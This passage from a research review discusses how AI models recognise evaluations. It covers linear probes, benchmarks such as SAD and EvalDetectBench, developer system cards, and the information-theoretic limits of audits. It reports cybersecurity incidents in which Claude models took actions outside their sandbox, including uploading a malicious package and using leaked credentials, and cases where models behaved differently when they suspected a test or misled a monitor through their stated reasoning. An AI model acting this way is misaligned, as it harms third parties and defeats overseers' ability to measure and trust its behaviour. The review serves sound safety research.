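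The two studies tested a few of the same models. Their results for the smallest Llama 3.2 agree closely, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 at layer 6. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Manek puts the best layer at 98% of the depth, while Nayan and colleagues put it at about 10% in both versions they tested. Manek's evidence for a shift in Gemma 2 also depends on the largest model, whose best AUROC was only 0.59. The top-scoring layer can easily change when several layers do about equally well, so the shift needs more evidence, at least in Gemma.

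The early peaks in Qwen 2.5 raise a more serious doubt. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the first of 48 layers performed best. Manek records activations as they enter a layer, so the first layer's activations are embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before it combines any words. Manek computes the direction from the activation at the token that gives an answer, such as "A" or "B", and scores a prompt by averaging over its tokens. If the study followed this description exactly, the direction at the first layer can reflect only differences between the embeddings of the answer tokens, and the score depends only on how often each token appears in the prompt. The score still reached an AUROC of 0.75, so an AUROC of this size on SAD doesn't require a model to recognise anything.

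The sign is also a problem. Manek's direction points from deployment to evaluation, and the AUROC treats deployment as the positive class, so the best layers, taken literally, rank the deployment questions as more test-like than the test questions. Manek warns against reading meaning into the sign, because the method uses different tokens to build the direction and to score prompts. But a probe that separates two groups without showing which one is the test provides little evidence that it has found a representation of being tested.

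### Probes and the models' own answers

Both studies also compared the probes with the models' own answers. Manek asked the models to classify the same SAD questions. The two Qwen models whose probes had the highest AUROC, 0.79, answered correctly 49% and 48% of the time, while the smallest Gemma 2, whose probe had an AUROC of 0.76, answered correctly 77% of the time. Across the models in the larger study, the correlation between the probe's AUROC and the model's skill at telling test transcripts from real ones was −0.11, not significantly different from zero.

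Both papers conclude that models represent more than they express. That may be true, but the comparison favours the probes, because the probe's figure comes from the best of dozens of layers while the model gives only one answer. The comparison also mixes two scales, AUROC and accuracy. With normal distributions of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%.

Nayan and colleagues found better evidence in a different experiment. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for SAD questions, then tested it on reworded versions of questions it had not seen. The rewording cut the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, but the classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to separate the two kinds of question when the model answered wrongly. On the original questions,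 the direction computed from other prompts reached an AUROC of only 0.71 in the same model. The classifier could learn any difference between the two groups of questions, including differences in subject matter that survive rewording, so its success is weaker evidence that the model represents being tested.

Pushing a model's activations along the direction tests whether the direction affects behaviour. Pushing at a single layer barely changed how well three models distinguished tests from real use, moving the AUROC of their answers by at most 0.017. Pushing at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random direction changed it by 0.009. The three-layer push also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, with more compliance when the push was towards "evaluation". A test that intervenes on only one layer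 can therefore miss a real effect.

### A model that marks what it recognises

In most of these experiments, the label records where a prompt came from, even if the model mistakes a benchmark question for an ordinary request or a real user's puzzle for an exam. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B in two stages so that it would reveal what it had recognised in each case.

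1. The model trained on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional series of AI models, called X100, that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. It then trained on examples of its own reasoning from which another model had removed all talk of evaluation and of the symbol, while the symbol stayed in the answers to test questions.

When the system prompt identified the model as an X100 model, it put the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and in 15% of its answers to WildChat prompts. On HarmBench the rate was 5%, but it rose to 94% when the system prompt also announced an evaluation. When the system prompt said there was no evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. The model described the question as a test in 3.4% of its reasoning traces, compared with 10.1% for the original model.

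The symbol's presence was correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test item (0.42), but not with remarks that the user intended to test the model (−0.09). The symbol is therefore a good label for whether the model noticed exam-like questions, but is less informative about whether it suspected the user of testing it.

The results also help to interpret Heidari and colleagues' 0.04 nats, because they show that two signs of awareness can be clearly related and still share less information than that when one of them is rare. Of 3,457 samples of reasoning, 119 described the question as a test. The symbol followed in 78% of these and 19% of the others. These counts give a mutual information of only 0.027 nats between the description and the symbol, out of a possible 0.150.

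Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built ten linear probes from the original model, so none had any information about the symbol, and chose the layer for each on separate data. The table shows AUROCs just before the model begins to reason, for the direction from the 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues also used and for the best of the ten probes. Donnelly and colleagues trained the best probe on points where the original model was about to remark on a test.

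| Prompts | 16 prompt pairs | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with optional cues of testing) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of testing) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The high values for BBH mean little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The best probe's median is also unremarkable compared with a baseline of 12 neutral directions, whose 95th percentile at the same position was 0.69. Several probes were near chance. Two more elaborate methods had medians of 0.72 and 0.63, also for the best of many variants. One of these methods reads off the words that the activations make more likely.

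### Why a probe built elsewhere can fail

In this model, pushing activations along the 16-pair direction raised the share of WildChat answers with the symbol from 15% to 38%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1%. A direction can therefore influence behaviour and still be useless for classifying a particular prompt. Suppose recognising a test moves the score along the direction by 1 unit, while differences in topic and wording give it a standard deviation of 5 units. The AUROC is then only 0.56, but a push of 20 units may still change what the model does. This could also explain why Heidari and colleagues could change what models said by pushing activations along a direction that barely predicted it.

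The 16 pairs state the setting outright. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* that probes can easily detect a setting stated this way. They put either "Your answer will be scored for correctness" or "A friend is asking you this casually" before the same question, and trained probes to tell which sentence the model had read. Accuracy rose from 71% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 100% in models with 30 and 235 billion. But the word "scored" is enough to tell these prompts apart, and a model may represent a setting it reads in the prompt differently from one it infers from a question's style.

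Fine-tuning may also have moved the relevant activations away from the probes' directions, although the effect of pushing suggests that the 16-pair direction kept some of its meaning. A probe trained on the symbol itself would show how much a linear probe could have extracted. An auditor of an ordinary model has no such symbol to train on, so a transferred probe is often the only kind available.

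| Study | Source of the direction | Test data | What the label records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and colleagues | 16 pairs that state the setting | MASK and WildChat | Source of the prompt | Above 0.7 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Contrasting prompts | SAD | Dataset's label | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| Manek | 203 synthetic pairs | SAD | Dataset's label | 0.59 to 0.87 |
| Donnelly and colleagues | The same 16 pairs | Four datasets, each scored separately | The model's own symbol | Median 0.49 |

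The first three rows give results at the best layer. The first and last rows use the same pairs, and the main difference between the two rows is probably the label. Comparing within a single dataset removes most of the differences in subject and style between MASK and WildChat, along with most of the separation.

Nayan and colleagues tried to remove the influence of format by using Devbunova's prompts, which include tests in conversational form and real requests in benchmark form. For ten Gemma models, the best-layer AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, not much lower than on SAD, so something other than format may contribute to the signal. But the average over layers was again near 0.5, so the result has the same weakness as before. The models' own judgements worsened more, with Gemma 2 9B's AUROC for telling tests from real use falling from 0.68 on ordinary transcripts to 0.51 on these prompts.

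Even the sign of a probe may not transfer from one benchmark to another. Heidari and colleagues set the threshold and orientation for Nemotron's probe score using two benchmarks other than MASK, one of arithmetic problems and one of common misconceptions. When they averaged the score over all tokens in a prompt, the middle and late layers separated MASK from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.3, and the resulting classifier did worse than chance on MASK.

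## Behavioural tests and reports on models in use

Outside evaluators often cannot read a model's activations, so they have to work from what the model writes and does. Because this behaviour is a function of the model's internal state, it can show that the model has some information about its situation, but not that it has none.

### Benchmarks of situational awareness

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAD, the dataset that several of the probe studies borrowed from. It has over 13,000 questions in seven task categories. Some ask a model to recognise its own writing or predict its own behaviour, and others ask whether a prompt comes from an internal evaluation or from real deployment. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far from the human baseline on certain tasks. Chat models did better on SAD than the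 base models they came from, but not on tests of general knowledge, so fine-tuning a model into an assistant seems to teach it something specific about its own circumstances.

Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use parts of the dataset. If test and deployment questions are equally common, the 77% accuracy of the smallest Gemma 2 in Manek's study amounts to at least 0.22 bits by Fano's inequality. Both figures cover only the replies that contained a recognisable label.

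*AwarenessBench* (2026) is broader, with 14,381 questions on 15 abilities. Li and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 66.1 out of 100. Li and colleagues also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, and the table shows the average scores on that subset.

| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| 12 engineers | 66.7 |
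| 12 PhD students | 65.8 |
| 12 high-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

The median model beat the human groups on only one ability, Stage Judgement, which uses 1,200 questions from SAD. Each question shows a piece of text and asks which stage it belongs to, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. The result is weak evidence because the subset contained only 20 of these questions, which gives a single model's score a margin of error of about 21 percentage points at 60% accuracy. The comparison may also favour the models, since few high-school students will have seen fine-tuning data.

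An overall awareness score cannot be converted into bits, because it doesn't concern any single variable. Even the benchmark's score for situational awareness averages four abilities. The planning questions are puzzles about stacking blocks, and models scored between about 25% and 98% on them. Skill at puzzles therefore probably explains much of the variation in the average.

A score on Stage Judgement alone can be converted. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and the four stages are equally common, its answers carry at least

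$$2 - H(0.4) - 0.4\log_2 3 = 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

about the stage, out of a possible 2. The true conversion is messier. Random guessing would score 27.8% rather than 25%, so some questions must have fewer than four options.

These bits also concern the wrong variable for an audit, because they measure how well the model classifies a text quoted to it. The model is taking a benchmark every time, so its own situation never varies and has no entropy. A high score shows that the model could recognise its situation from similar cues, but not that it does so without being asked.

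### Recognising evaluations

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise evaluations in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues in *EvalDetectBench*, models read 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and answered questions about whether each came from an evaluation. Among nine frontier models, the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

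Needham and colleagues chose five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. *EvalDetectBench* instead chooses up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts to find the best combination. Each transcript's score is the share of "evaluation" answers. Across 12 models, this method gave AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. With the fixed questions, some models' AUROC was up to 0.08 lower. In all three families of closed models, the newest member scored highest. The published values are probably slightly too high because they include the transcripts used to choose the questions.

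The table converts these results into bits, assuming that tests and real use are equally common and that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The normal distribution is a rough approximation, since five yes-or-no answers give only six possible scores.

| Result | AUROC | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| *EvalDetectBench*, lowest of 12 models | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Needham and colleagues, best model overall | 0.83 | 0.27 |
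| *EvalDetectBench*, best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Needham and colleagues, best result on agents | 0.95 | 0.59 |

If only 1% of interactions were tests, the 0.40 bits would shrink to about 0.02.

The wording of the question can affect the result more than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but over 89% when asked about the origin of the same transcripts. An auditor who had asked only about motivation would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not recognise these tests.

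Li and colleagues treat the result of direct questioning as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, because a model that cannot tell an evaluation from real use when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the questions bring out everything the model can do and that the model answers honestly. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the assumption of honesty. As a measure of how much information the model has, the result is a lower bound, like any other behavioural score.

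A question that mentions evaluation may make a model say "evaluation" more often. This doesn't change AUROC if it raises the scores of tests and real conversations equally, because their ranking stays the same. AUROC doesn't correct for this bias if the question mainly affects ambiguous conversations.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Developers also count how often a model brings up testing on its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes about a new model) described a rise from 20% to 80% during training. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly higher stated evaluation awareness than in earlier models. The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the rates as significant and adds that the model does not always put its awareness into words.

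Counts of how often a model comments on being tested depend on the model's style. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview made such comments about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the difference mostly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them. Anthropic's measurements of activations suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

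The most recent figures also come from looking inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post rightly criticises the system card for giving neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. By Anthropic's own definition, awareness affected what the model did in those transcripts, and readers need to know whether it made the model look safer than it is.

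None of these percentages can be converted into bits, because they all come from tests and the conversion also requires the rate for real interactions. Suppose the same procedure flagged 43% of tests and 1% of real interactions. If tests and real interactions were equally common, the flag would carry 0.23 bits about *S*. If it instead flagged 30% of real interactions, it would carry only 0.013 bits, and the 43% would mostly reflect the model's tendency to treat any interaction as a possible test. Developers could make these figures much more useful by publishing the rate for real traffic next to the rate for tests.

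Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own evaluations unreliable because the model so often said it was being tested. The decision seems right, but the evaluations might have been just as unreliable if the model had said nothing, and the evaluator would have had less reason to notice. If a developer trained a model to stop making such remarks, the evaluator would give an assessment, but the tests would be no more reliable.

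Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Evidence, conclusion and action

In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

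In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic inferred that Claude had believed the targets were simulated, because Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that they were. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew that inference as too strong and reported experiments that examine the model's evidence, conclusions and actions separately.

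To test whether the outputs Mythos 5 had received indicated a real system, the researchers gave each one to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of them did. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the system as real for only 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated for 72% and did not address the question for the rest.

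Part of this gap may arise because a direct question can bring out judgements that a model wouldn't write down unprompted. The 79% would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of genuinely simulated outputs that the copies call real. If that share were also 79%, their judgements would give no information about whether an output was real or simulated.

A second incident is a closer comparison because the model, an unreleased research model, spent a long time discussing whether the internet it had reached was real. In its reasoning, it classified 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy classified 66% of the same evidence as real. When the researchers replayed the period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

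Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this, because many training environments are simulations. A model that has learned to expect simulations needs strong evidence to conclude that an environment is real. If only one environment in a thousand is real, a clue that is 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one raises the probability that the environment is real to only about 9%. But the separate copies had the same training and still judged most of the evidence to be real, so this expectation cannot explain the whole gap, and the context of the task must have made a difference.

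A model may not act on what it concludes about its situation, so an auditor who watches only its actions can miss what it has registered. Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, the researchers edited the transcript to add evidence that the system was real, and let the model continue. This raised the share of continuations that said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead with actions outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a coin toss had decided whether to add the evidence, the model's statements would give about 0.49 bits of information on the toss, and its actions almost none.

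Stronger evidence did change the actions. When one line explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The research model stopped its attack in the original run after recognising the name of a real company, but when the researchers resampled from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

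Claude Opus 4.7 reached the right conclusion about *S* in its reasoning, that the target was a real company, but still did harm because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It assumed this because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. The model would have scored well on an audit of whether it could tell real systems from simulated ones. It lacked information about a different variable, whether it had permission to attack, and almost never questioned its assumption about that. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

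### When measurement changes behaviour

All estimators and certificates in the earlier sections assume that the samples come from the distribution the auditor cares about. A system that recognises the audit can break this assumption. Suppose it does harm in 1% of real interactions and never during an audit. After a million audited interactions without harm, a standard 95% confidence bound puts the rate of harm below about three in a million. This is correct for audits, but the rate in real use is more than 3,000 times that bound. Collecting more audit samples would make the auditor more confident without correcting the error.

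Replaying real conversations in a laboratory doesn't automatically solve this. The auditor labels them "real", but the system processes them during an audit and may be able to tell from the surroundings. The audit then measures the system's information about where prompts come from. No estimator can detect its information about being audited, because it is being audited in every conversation.

The problem weakens claims that a system doesn't know its situation far more than warnings that it does. If a system's answers reveal 0.4 bits about *S* during an audit, it held at least that much at the time, whatever it does elsewhere. But an estimate near zero may only mean that the system was hiding what it knew. Even without deliberate deception, answers can depend on who seems likely to read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and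 in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario with simulated systems, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of their runs, and only when they had stated that the environment was fake. They were correct, so the result does not show how often they would do the same to a real system, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

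If the system cannot tell an audit from real use, the problem disappears. A system's behaviour can differ between the two only as far as its inputs do. Suppose half of all interactions belong to the audit, and a single input carries at most *I* bits about which half it belongs to. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates divergence to differences in probability, then implies that the rate of any behaviour in response to that input differs between audit and use by at most

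$$\sqrt{2\ln 2 \cdot I}.$$

For 0.001 bits, this bound is 3.7 percentage points. An auditor who knows how the inputs differ can often find a tighter bound. In the earlier example, where a detail reveals the setting in one interaction out of a thousand, the inputs also carry 0.001 bits, but the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Some evaluators try to get close to this condition by drawing prompts from real traffic. In a method that Williams, Raymond and Carroll proposed in 2025, the auditor takes a real conversation, removes the last reply, and has the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tested how much this helps, using conversations from six models. They had each model rewrite up to nine of the final messages, then judge how test-like the result was. Which model wrote the original conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the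 variance in these judgements, and this share did not fall steadily as the models rewrote more messages. The earlier messages apparently keep the original model's style, so another model could recognise that it did not write them. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test, which is easy for a developer with its own traffic but hard for an outside evaluator.

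Developers can also study real use directly, which avoids the sampling problem because there is no separate audit for the system to recognise. However, they learn about harm only after it has happened, and they have to find it among an enormous number of records. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of relevant ones. A later search of 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no further cases as severe as the known four.

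Automated reviewers can also take a model's account of its situation at face value. When one of Anthropic's monitors could see Mythos 5's reasoning in the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. It flagged about 50% when it could not see the reasoning.

A developer choosing between two safety tests would want to know which one the model is less likely to recognise. The best model in *EvalDetectBench* extracted about 0.4 bits of a possible 1, so even strong models are far from certain on many transcripts. Some people conclude that measuring situational awareness adds little, because recent models are so aware of their circumstances that we learn little from another high score. This is a good argument against another test of whether models can recognise evaluations at all, but a much weaker one against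 measuring how recognisable each evaluation is.
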